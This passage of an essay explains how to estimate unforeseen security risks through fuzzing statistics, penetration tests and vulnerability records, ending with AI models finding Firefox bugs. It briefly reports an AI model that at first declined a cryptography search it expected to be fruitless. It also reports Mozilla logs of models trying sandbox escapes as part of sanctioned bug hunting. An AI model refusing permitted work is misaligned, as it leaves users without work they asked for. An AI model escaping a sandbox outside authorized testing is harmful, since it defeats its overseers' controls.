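Steele and Stefánsson make a similar distinction. They doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all for every other way the world might be. But they think a person can suspect that something is missing and give that suspicion a probability, much as a cyclist can allow for "some unusual road incident" without picturing a flock of swooping magpies. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might favour the plan under every outcome they can describe and still reject it, because earlier technologies had bad effects that nobody foresaw.

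They also propose a test for such figures, called Awareness Reflection. Someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives 40% to sun, 40% to cloud and 20% to some weather they haven't thought of. If they expect that, on average, they would give that unknown weather 30% after finding out what it was, they should give it 30% now. By the same reasoning, a security team that expects its next review to double its estimate for unlisted channels should double it today. The test exposes inconsistency, but a team whose estimate is far too low will still pass if it expects to keep that estimate.

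### When the argument itself may be wrong

The team's figure of 0.1% rests on an argument: these twelve channels are the only ones that matter, and the estimates for them are right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that every calculated risk is really a probability given that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. X can happen when A is true or when A is false, and these cases don't overlap, so

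P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, each term on the right is a product:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

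The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of a large database of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, but many flaws don't affect a paper's conclusion, and biomedical papers are only loosely comparable to a security assessment.

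The flaw can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from the way it loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces more. Kelvin's error is the closest to an unimagined channel, because neither checking the arithmetic nor comparing the model with the physics of the day would have revealed it.

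One analysis put the chance that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues note that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of error overall. After the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for so long, but nobody would be left to notice on a planet that had not survived. Their corrected limit, less than one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original. So a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and P(X | not A) can be very small.

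According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning behind that figure was wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the probability of disaster would be 10^−12, which is 10^28 times the figure in the talk.

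Doubt about an argument could lower a moderate risk estimate, but it tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other number is higher. A second, independent argument makes it less likely that both are wrong, which is how Ord and colleagues answer the objection that the method would condemn everything because no argument is certain. Mangano and a colleague had made three safety arguments for the Geneva collider, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. The risk estimate rises even if the formula itself is in doubt. If there is a 90% chance that the whole approach is mistaken and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance of one in a million brings the total to about one in ten million.

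P(X | not A) is the catch-all again, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. But the signing-server team can use the formula to calculate how large it could be before the directors' limit is broken. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the team's argument is wrong. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.8 × 0.1%, or 0.08%, which leaves 0.92 percentage points of the 1% limit. The server then meets the limit only if the chance of a breach, given a wrong argument, is at most 0.92% / 0.2, or 4.6% a year. The team can at least discuss whether that is plausible. It should worry more about a flaw in its argument than a physicist would, because an attacker will look for one.

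### Refusing a single number

Some people think even this discussion gives guesses more authority than they deserve. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where nobody can measure them. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty, and an unlisted channel looks like a clear case of it. A reader who sees only a figure of 10% in a safety case can't tell whether it is based on a hundred audits or a hunch, and so can't tell how much to rely on it.

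Imprecise probability replaces the single figure with a set of probability assignments that a person considers reasonable, and applies Bayes' rule to each one. Kyburg, in *Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, calls this a natural and simple extension of the usual theorem, though the statistician Ronald Fisher had insisted that the theorem needs an exact starting probability. For the signing server, the team might accept any starting probability of an unlisted channel between 1% and 50%, and any chance between 0.1% and 99% that ten years would pass quietly if one existed. After the update, the probability of an unlisted channel lies between about 0.001% and 50%, so the lower end has fallen a thousandfold and the upper end has barely moved. This range accurately reflects what ten quiet years prove to a team that can't say whether a breach would have shown.

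The standard reply is that the directors have to make a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), on the risk from advanced AI, argues that anyone who has to choose must rely on rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also an option. The engineers who worried about Challenger had no data from large trials either. On this view, directors who approve the server have acted on a probability for the unlisted channels, whether or not they wrote it down.

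I think approval under a fixed limit commits the directors only to a ceiling on the unlisted risk. If the limit is 1% and the listed risk is 0.1%, they are treating the unlisted risk as no more than about 0.9%, and any figure from zero to 0.9% would justify the same decision.

 

An imprecise range is enough to settle some cases. If the whole range for the unlisted risk lies below the 0.9% ceiling, the directors can approve the server, and if it all lies above, they should refuse. But the range could easily straddle the ceiling here. Directors who always go by the upper end will then refuse almost any new system, and those who always go by the lower end will approve almost any. Picking a point in the middle means choosing a single probability after all. To bring the upper end down, the directors need evidence on how likely it is that an unlisted channel would have been discovered by now,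 which is the same probability that was missing from Bayes' rule.

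## What does a search that finds nothing prove?

Instead of waiting for more quiet years, the signing-server team can hire people to attack the server, or run a program that feeds it millions of malformed files, and count how often an attack works. If none does, the team can use the number of failed attempts to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds. How far the team can trust this limit depends on who made the attempts and how.

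### No success in n attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same unknown chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a long run of failures surprising, so the team can reject any p that gives such a run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

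p ≈ 3/n.

If a team makes n attempts and all of them fail, it can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is 1%, because if the true rate were 1% or more, all 300 attempts would fail at most about 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which the team could calculate only if it had a starting probability for each possible rate.

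In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. After n failures, each value has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is the weighted average of p, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2).

The rule of succession gives 0.33% after 300 failures, about a third of the figure from the rule of three, because the 0.33% is an average and not an upper limit.

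The team could count each of the server's ten quiet years as one failed attempt. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 30% on the yearly chance of a breach, and the rule of succession gives an estimate of 8.3%. The exact upper bound is 26%, because the rule of three is a rough approximation for small n. To reach the directors' 1% limit, the company would need about 300 quiet years under the rule of three, or 98 under the rule of succession.

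Laplace used his rule to calculate the odds that the Sun would rise the next day. Five thousand years of sunrises gave about 1.8 million to 1, but he added that anyone who understood why the Sun rises should be far more confident. The team also knows more than the count, but most of what it knows should make it less confident. Attackers get better tools, so next year will differ from last year. A year in which nobody attacked the server shouldn't count as an attempt, and 300 uses of the same trick should count as little more than one. Even a deliberate search may involve less effort than it seems to. For example, an AI model working on cryptography at first declined to search because it expected to find nothing.

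### Things seen only once

Both rules use only the number of failures. A tester usually learns more, because every attempt shows something about how the system behaves, and the rarest behaviours give a clue to how much is still unseen.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed this idea while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. As part of the key for each message, the sender picked a group of three letters from a book, and some groups were more popular than others. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next message would use a group the codebreakers had already seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter in an online textbook, simulates a simplified version. In 2,000 messages, 1,009 different groups appeared, and 802 of those appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next message uses a new group is the number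 of these singletons divided by the number of samples:

802 / 2,000 = 40.1%.

In 1,000 further messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

This works because, if the messages are independent draws from the same source, any of them could equally well have arrived last. The last message's group would have been new only if no other message in the sample used it. That is true of 802 of the 2,000 messages, the singletons. Their share of the sample therefore estimates the chance that the next message uses a new group. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many groups the book contains or how popular each one is.

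Software testers face a similar problem when they use a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of random or altered inputs and checks whether any make the software fail. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices. The certification scheme had no rule for how much fuzzing was enough, and each tester decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

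A tester who has found no bugs has no bugs to count as singletons. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, gets around this by counting the program's behaviours instead, much as an ecologist counts insect species in a rainforest. One "species" might be a particular path through the code. Now split each path in two: the inputs that follow it safely and the inputs that trigger a bug on it. If the fuzzer has found no bugs, it has never seen any of the bug-triggering species. An input that triggers a bug must therefore reveal a new species, so

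P(next input triggers a bug) ≤ P(next input reveals a new species).

We can estimate the right-hand side from the fuzzer's singletons. Software testers call the left-hand side the residual risk, using the term more narrowly than NIST does.

Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

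This small probability applies to a single input, and an attacker can try millions. If the discovery rate stayed the same, another 124.8 million inputs would reveal about 95 new paths, so the estimate doesn't rule out finding a bug by repeating the whole campaign.

Some computer scientists doubted that testers could extrapolate at all. John Rushby argued in the early 1990s that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them. Software can work perfectly for one input and fail for the next, so a test gives information only about the cases it covers. Böhme replies that the newer statistical methods don't assume smoothness, and that typical programs don't resemble the extreme counterexamples people invent. His results partly support him. He forecast how much of the image library's code AFL would later cover, and 8 of his 11 forecasts were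 within one percentage point. But a forecast made after ten minutes put coverage at 71.7% by fifteen minutes, and the true figure was 83.3%, because AFL had reached a new part of the program that the earlier data gave no sign of.

### Two errors in opposite directions

The rule of three doesn't apply to AFL's search of the image library, because it requires every input to have had the same chance of causing a crash. AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and makes small changes to it, so later inputs start from better places than earlier ones. If the rule did apply, 124.8 million inputs without a crash would put the chance of a crash below 1 in 40 million per input, about 30 times lower than the Good–Turing figure.

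A bug might appear only when a file begins with four particular bytes. A fuzzer that tries random bytes has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it with each input. If the fuzzer can detect when one byte is right before moving on to the next, it might need only about a thousand tries. Millions of failures before it finds the first byte are little help in predicting what it will do afterwards.

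When a fuzzer learns, the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the search, which Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They found that estimators designed for blind fuzzers then substantially understate the risk. A tester who stops when such an estimate falls to the permitted level might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to actually reach it.

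The opposite error arises because one input usually runs many pieces of code, and some pieces can run only after others. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program with a long, rarely used branch. After 99 inputs, four pieces of code have run exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 4/99, or about 0.04. The 100th input enters the long branch and runs about a thousand new pieces. Now 1,021 pieces have run exactly once, and the estimate jumps to 10.21, which can't be a probability. The estimate can exceed 1 because Good–Turing here estimates the average number of new pieces the next input will reach, not the chance that it will reach any.

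Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. In the example, three of the 100 inputs do, so the estimate is 0.03. They tested both methods on eight real programs, running a non-learning fuzzer 20 times on each. The new method had a smaller error on all eight. Its error ranged from 2% of the Good–Turing error for the database program SQLite to 95% for the image library libpng. In SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The new method's estimate reached that level after 7 minutes, and the Good–Turing estimate only after almost 6 hours.

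The fuzzer still reaches new code much more often than it finds a bug. For four programs with bugs that it could find within a day, Good–Turing overstated the chance of finding one by a factor of roughly 100 to 3,600, and the new method by roughly 40 to 350. The new method's overestimate was therefore about 3 to 20 times smaller, less than the improvement of "one to two orders of magnitude" stated in the paper's abstract.

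The errors from learning and from dependence don't reliably cancel. Lee and Böhme also tested fuzzers that learn, using two of the estimators that Böhme and colleagues proposed in 2021. On average, one put the chance of reaching new code about 2,600 times too low and the other about 70 times too high. Adding the correction for dependence reduced the overestimate to about 33 times. A tester who wants a cautious limit can use an estimator that errs on the high side, but if a safety case reports only the estimate, its readers can't see how much the result depends on the choice of method.

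Estimates of how many bugs remain can also miss bugs too rare to have appeared yet. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* considers a program with two groups of bugs, one much harder to find than the other. Suppose 100 bugs each turn up once in 1,000 inputs and another 100 each turn up once in a billion. After a million inputs, the tester has almost certainly seen all of the easy bugs many times and none of the hard ones. The results would look the same if the program had only the 100 easy bugs. The paper concludes that nobody can predict how many bugs a fuzzer would eventually find, however long it has already run.

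### What two teams both find

Two separate searches can also give an estimate of what both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two security teams examine the same system without talking to each other. Each finds 20 flaws, and 10 of these are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If those flaws are typical, it has found about half of all the flaws there are, which makes the total about 40. In general, if the teams find a and b flaws and have m in common, the estimated total is

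N ≈ ab / m.

Here the teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so about 10 remain. But if both teams find nothing, the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no estimate.

The formula also assumes that the flaws one team finds are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. Suppose that 20 of the 40 flaws are easy, with each team having a 90% chance of finding any one of them, and the other 20 are hard, with a 10% chance. Each team still finds about 20 flaws (18 easy and 2 hard), but they now have about 16 in common, because both find nearly all the easy ones. The formula gives a total of about 24, so the teams would think they had missed about one flaw when they had missed about 16.

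Similar training has this effect because people who learned from the same textbooks and use the same tools tend to find the same flaws easy to spot. Flaws that neither team knows how to look for appear on neither list, so the estimate would be the same whether there were none of them or a thousand. Two teams of cryptographers reviewing the mathematics of RSA in 1990 might have agreed closely, and both would probably have missed Kocher's timing attack.

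Designers of safety-critical software have made a similar assumption. They sometimes have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on, expecting that a mistake in one version will seldom appear in the others. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that experiments cannot confirm that the versions fail independently at the very low failure rates aircraft need, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

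A company can hire teams with different backgrounds, such as one that attacks software and one that attacks hardware. Together they will probably find more flaws, but they will find fewer of the same ones. This smaller overlap raises the estimated total, possibly well above the true number. In a safety case, it is better to overestimate the total than to underestimate it.

### How much reliability can testing show?

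Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate the reliability that regulators expect of life-critical systems. A common requirement is a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a good statistical estimate would require several.

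Fixing bugs along the way and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. In one experiment they cite, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first repair and the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They quote the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood, who called such methods "useless in the face of such ultra-high reliability requirements".

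The exception is a system that rarely receives inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a month needs only 16 days. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He accepts that doing so won't always be practical, but argues that engineers who merely follow a standard instead may miss chances to reduce risk. The signing server might qualify, since the company releases only a few updates a month. Testing could show that ordinary updates almost never make the server fail, but it would not cover the unusual updates an attacker would send.

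Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a more general argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Under Laplace's assumption, the chance that a system which has survived n trials will survive another m is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is almost exactly one half. So someone who starts with no knowledge of a system and watches it run for ten years without failing should give it about an even chance of running for another ten. Anyone much more confident than that must have a reason other than the record, such as a simple design or a proof.

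Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines such a reason with the record. Laplace's rule requires a probability for every possible failure rate, but here the assessor states only the part of that distribution they can defend and assumes the worst about the rest.

For example, suppose the team can justify a probability θ that the server has no unlisted channel an attacker could use. If there is one, let q be the yearly chance of a breach through it. After n quiet years, the chance of a breach through an unlisted channel next year is

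(1 − θ) q(1 − q)^n / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n].

The team doesn't know q, so it uses the value that gives the highest chance of a breach next year. If q were close to 1, a breach would almost certainly have happened already, and if q were close to 0, a breach next year would be unlikely too. After ten quiet years, the worst value of q is about 10%. With θ at 90%, the chance of a breach next year is at most 0.37%. It could have been as high as 10% before the ten quiet years, so they reduced that maximum by a factor of about 27.

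The result is below the 0.9% ceiling that the directors' limit leaves for unlisted channels, and would stay there as long as θ was at least about 78%. This is more useful than the 8.3% from Laplace's rule, but most of the gain comes from θ. The team would have to justify its value for θ with evidence other than the quiet years, or it would be counting those years twice. The calculation also assumes that the company would notice every breach and that q doesn't change. If attackers improve, q will be higher next year than it was in any of the last ten.

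### When someone else searches

These limits all describe what would happen if the same kind of search continued. Böhme says a tester can use Good–Turing to estimate the chance that an attacker will find a missed vulnerability, if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. He gives the example of a flaw in an Android app that appears only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, it will never find the flaw, and the estimate of the remaining risk won't include it.

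The fuzzer must also detect a flaw when it reaches one. In the image-library test, AFL relied on a tool that detects memory errors, so it would have missed an input that gave an ordinary user an administrator's powers without causing such an error. The limits therefore cover only the flaws that the fuzzer can reach and detect.

A new searcher often finds flaws that earlier ones missed. Microsoft describes testers running a sophisticated fuzzer for millions of rounds until it seems to have found everything, then somebody writing a new one in five lines of Python and finding many more bugs. It concludes that the chance of finding a bug depends more on the fuzzer than on the product, and expects twelve different fuzzers running for a month to find more good bugs than one running for a year. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that a human auditor found 29 new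 vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which was already undergoing continuous fuzzing. Researchers can learn how common such finds are from field data on bugs, but not from the fuzzer's own statistics.

A limit from one search can carry over to another if the two don't differ too much. Suppose that, on each try, an attacker is at most k times as likely as the tester to choose any particular input. Then

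P(attacker's next input succeeds) ≤ k × P(tester's next input succeeds).

If the attacker uses the same fuzzer in the same way, k is 1 and the tester's limit applies unchanged. If the attacker knows the faulty processor's one bad pair of numbers, k is about 3 × 10^38 and the limit is useless. If the signing-server team tests the server only with files, its next test has no chance of measuring power consumption, and no value of k is large enough to cover an attacker who measures it.

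## What do penetration tests and bug records show?

A fuzzer only tries inputs, but the signing-server team could also hire people to break in by any means they can think of. This is called a penetration test. With the client's permission, the testers attack the real system or a copy of it, then report how they got in or, if they failed, what they tried.

### What a clean report covers

Penetration testers work under a contract that sets limits criminals don't have to observe. The contract specifies which machines, buildings and staff the testers may target, how long they have (often a week or two), and the rules, which usually forbid anything illegal or destructive. The client needs these limits because a tester who blackmails an operator does real harm.

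Suppose the company pays for two weeks of testing. The testers are allowed to pose as maintenance workers, plant an infected memory stick, add a malicious file to the updates and attack the signing software. They aren't allowed to bribe or threaten anyone, and they don't have time to tamper with hardware before delivery. If every attempt fails, the team has learned something about four of the twelve channels it listed, but its estimates for the other eight should stay roughly the same.

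Testers don't have to stick to the client's list, though, which is one of the best reasons to hire them. A tester might notice that the server room shares a wall with an office for rent, and try to pick up the server's radio emissions from there. If that works, the team has found a thirteenth channel and knows that its list was incomplete.

A failure to find a channel is much weaker evidence. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that an unlisted channel exists, and an 80% chance that the testers would find it if it did. A clean report then lowers the 10% to 2.2%. But if the channel can only be found with equipment the testers didn't bring, the figure should stay at 10%. The team could plant flaws in a copy of the server and count how many the testers find, but that would measure their success rate only for the kinds of flaw the team knows how to plant.

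The result also depends on how the testers organise their work. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* presents evidence that teams of bug hunters are more effective when they work breadth-first, covering many targets before going deep into any one. Two equally skilled teams could therefore each spend two weeks on the same server and report different findings. A client who gets a report that lists no vulnerabilities should ask for a log of what the testers tried and for how long.

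### Does the supply of flaws run out?

If people keep finding and fixing flaws in a program, the number left should shrink and later searches should find fewer. A falling rate of discovery would then be some evidence that few flaws remain.

Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote the internet guidelines on threat models, looked for such a fall in a US government index of published flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, he reports no clear downward trend in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

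Pooling all 1,391 usable flaws did produce a falling curve, with a half-life of about 2.8 years. (The paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.) The curve also implied a total of only 1,521 flaws, which would mean people had already found more than 90% of them. Rescorla didn't trust this result. Pooling exaggerates the decline because a program released three years ago can't yet have any ten-year-old flaws. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. They didn't show that the rate was constant either, because each of the four systems had only 39 to 111 flaws and the quarterly counts varied widely.

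Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested the idea on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They checked old versions of the source code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared. Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 were already present in the first version studied. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. The researchers fitted seven standard models to the data, and only one passed their tests. Under that model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 40.

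The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because neither could measure how hard people looked for flaws. The number of reports depends on that effort as well as on the number of flaws. Reports about OpenBSD could have halved because bug hunters lost interest in old code, and the count for Windows could have stayed steady while the number of remaining flaws fell, if more people were searching each year. Ozment and Schechter point out that flaw reports don't record how many people searched, how long they spent or how skilled they were.

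Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, bringing it to 263 flaws, and added 1,630 Firefox browser flaws from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs were becoming more secure and had fewer flaws left, although newer code was not necessarily better than older code. In 2026, Firefox's developers had an unusually good chance to check these conclusions.

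### How long flaws survive and who else finds them

Software that has been in use for years can still contain undiscovered flaws. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated how long 5,914 flaws had lasted in 11 open-source projects. The average was about four years, but it varied by project, from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The lifetimes of memory-related flaws did not fall significantly when projects started using fuzzers.

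The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. With an average of four years, about 22% of the surviving flaws are found each year, however old they are, and about 8% of the original flaws would remain after ten years. Flaws probably last longer than this on average, because the researchers could only include those that somebody had found and fixed, not those still in the code.

Attackers know about some flaws long before the public does. A flaw is called a zero-day while the software's maker doesn't know about it. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon of the research organisation RAND obtained data from a private group on 207 zero-day exploits (working attacks) it had collected between 2002 and 2016. She reports that the underlying flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within about 1.5 years,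 and another quarter lasted more than 9.5.

Ablon also calculated how often somebody else found and published one of the group's flaws, which she calls the collision rate. It was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.7% over a year and 40% over the full 14 years. Ablon offers two explanations for the low yearly rate. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. Fixing a flaw barely hinders an attacker who has plenty of others to use, but it may remove the only way in if flaws are rare and hard to find. As with capture–recapture, we can't tell from the overlap alone which explanation is right, because the overlap also depends on how differently the groups search.

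Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out another limit. The collision rate counts flaws that became public, but the people most worried about undisclosed flaws want to know how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret.

### The cost of the next flaw

The number of reports can also fall because the remaining flaws are harder to find. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs to measure how much harder.

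Böhme and Falk found that with twice as many machines, a fuzzer can find the same bugs in half the time. On a set of programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But to find one more new bug in the same amount of time, a tester might need twice as many machines, and to find another after that, twice as many again. The 512-machine result comes from speeding up recordings of single runs, which assumes that machines can share their discoveries instantly, so in practice a tester would need more machines.

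This happens because some flaws are much harder to find than others. If a flaw turns up with probability p on each input, a fuzzer that doesn't learn will almost certainly miss it when the number of inputs, n, is much smaller than 1/p, and almost certainly find it when n is much larger. Suppose one flaw turns up once in 1,000 inputs, another once in 2,000, another once in 4,000 and so on. Each time n doubles, the fuzzer can find roughly one more flaw. It would find about 11 flaws with a million inputs, and only about 21 with a billion. Böhme and Falk found this pattern in simulations where a few flaws were easy to find and a great many were very hard. It would not hold if all the flaws were equally hard to find, or if only one were left.

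In Böhme and Falk's example, Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 100 times as many machines, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another 100-fold increase, to 250 million machines, to find five more, which seems to favor defenders. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with only twice Google's machines finds a bug at about 15% or less, but this seems too low by their own rule. A 100-fold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so five bugs is an average of about 0.75 per doubling. If such finds are independent, the chance of at least one is about 53%.

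The larger problem is the assumption that the attacker uses the same fuzzer. The probability p depends on both the flaw and the method used to find it. Cornelius Aschermann, a fuzzing researcher whom Böhme and Falk quote, points out that better ways of altering inputs can reduce the effort of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. For example, a fuzzer that uses the grammar of a file format doesn't waste most of its inputs on files that the program rejects at once. It might then hit a flaw once in a thousand tries that the old method would hit once in a trillion.

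### What AI found in Firefox

Firefox is a good example of what happens when a new way of finding bugs arrives. Mozilla, which develops the browser, had been fuzzing it for years, and outside researchers also searched it for flaws. Mozilla had experimented with AI models for a few years, and in early 2026 it began using them, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to look for bugs on a large scale.

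Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the developers' own counts as of May. They fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 for a single release, Firefox 150, and outsiders reported 41. The other 111 were split roughly equally among bugs Mythos Preview found in other releases, those other AI models found, and those found by older methods such as fuzzing. AI models used by Mozilla therefore found about four-fifths of the bugs fixed that month.

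Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. This doesn't mean there were 180 ways to take over a computer, because Mozilla bases the rating on how the browser crashes and doesn't usually build an attack to check. Firefox also runs web pages in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges, so an attacker generally needs to combine several bugs.

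One of the bugs, in the code that handles a simple page element, was 15 years old, and another, in a feature for transforming documents, was 20. A third appeared when a table had more than 65,535 rows of a particular kind. Fuzzers had missed it for years, even though a very small file could trigger it. If Firefox flaws followed the exponential curve with its four-year average, fewer than 1 in 100 would last 20 years.

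The models succeeded partly because they could test their own findings. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, models reported so many false alarms that expanding the work was impractical. In the newer system, a model is told that a certain file contains a bug and instructed to find it and build a test case. The model can run the test and discard the suspected bug if nothing happens. The system was especially useful for finding sandbox escapes, which fuzzers seldom find.

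Effort also rose, so the jump in April doesn't reflect the method alone. Mozilla ran many searches in parallel, and more than 100 people contributed code to the project. But more fuzzing could hardly have produced the same result. If each doubling of Mozilla's fuzzing had found ten new bugs, finding 271 would have taken 27 doublings, or more than 100 million times as many machines.

The April figures also cast doubt on how much anyone could infer from the earlier record. A steady 20 to 30 fixes a month gave people little reason to expect that a different searcher would soon find hundreds of bugs. Shi and colleagues may well have been right that people had removed many of Firefox's flaws by 2020, and some of the bugs from 2026 were in code written later. The totals are not directly comparable, because databases often group several bugs under one entry. In Firefox 150, three entries covered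 316 bugs.

In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla called the defects "finite" and expected that developers could finally find them all. A fixed piece of code does contain a finite number of mistakes, and defenders who use the new method first can remove many of them before attackers find them. But by May, Mozilla had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and its programmers keep adding code.

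Mozilla's logs also record many failed attempts by the models to escape the sandbox by tampering with the shared templates that the browser's privileged code uses to build objects. Human researchers had earlier escaped this way, and Mozilla responded by locking the templates by default. These logged failures are better evidence than a clean report without a log, because the developers can see which attack failed and why.

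### Were any of the flaws new in kind?

Mozilla hasn't said what share of its AI-found bugs were of a new kind, but it has released details of twelve, and all of them fit familiar categories. At least five involve a program that keeps using memory after releasing it, which programmers have known about for decades. The others include reading past the end of a buffer, a number too large for the space reserved for it, and too much trust in data from a less secure process. If the twelve were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 22% of all the AI-found bugs were of a new kind. Mozilla describes its selection as somewhat arbitrary, so even that limit is uncertain.

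SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports Mozilla's view that an elite human researcher could have found all 271. Ablon could also sort the private group's zero-days into ordinary types of memory and logic error, including 58 heap overflows and 40 stack overflows, both of which involve writing past the end of a block of memory. These records mostly show that experts had missed many flaws they would have recognised at once, and provide much less evidence about channels that experts would not have recognised.

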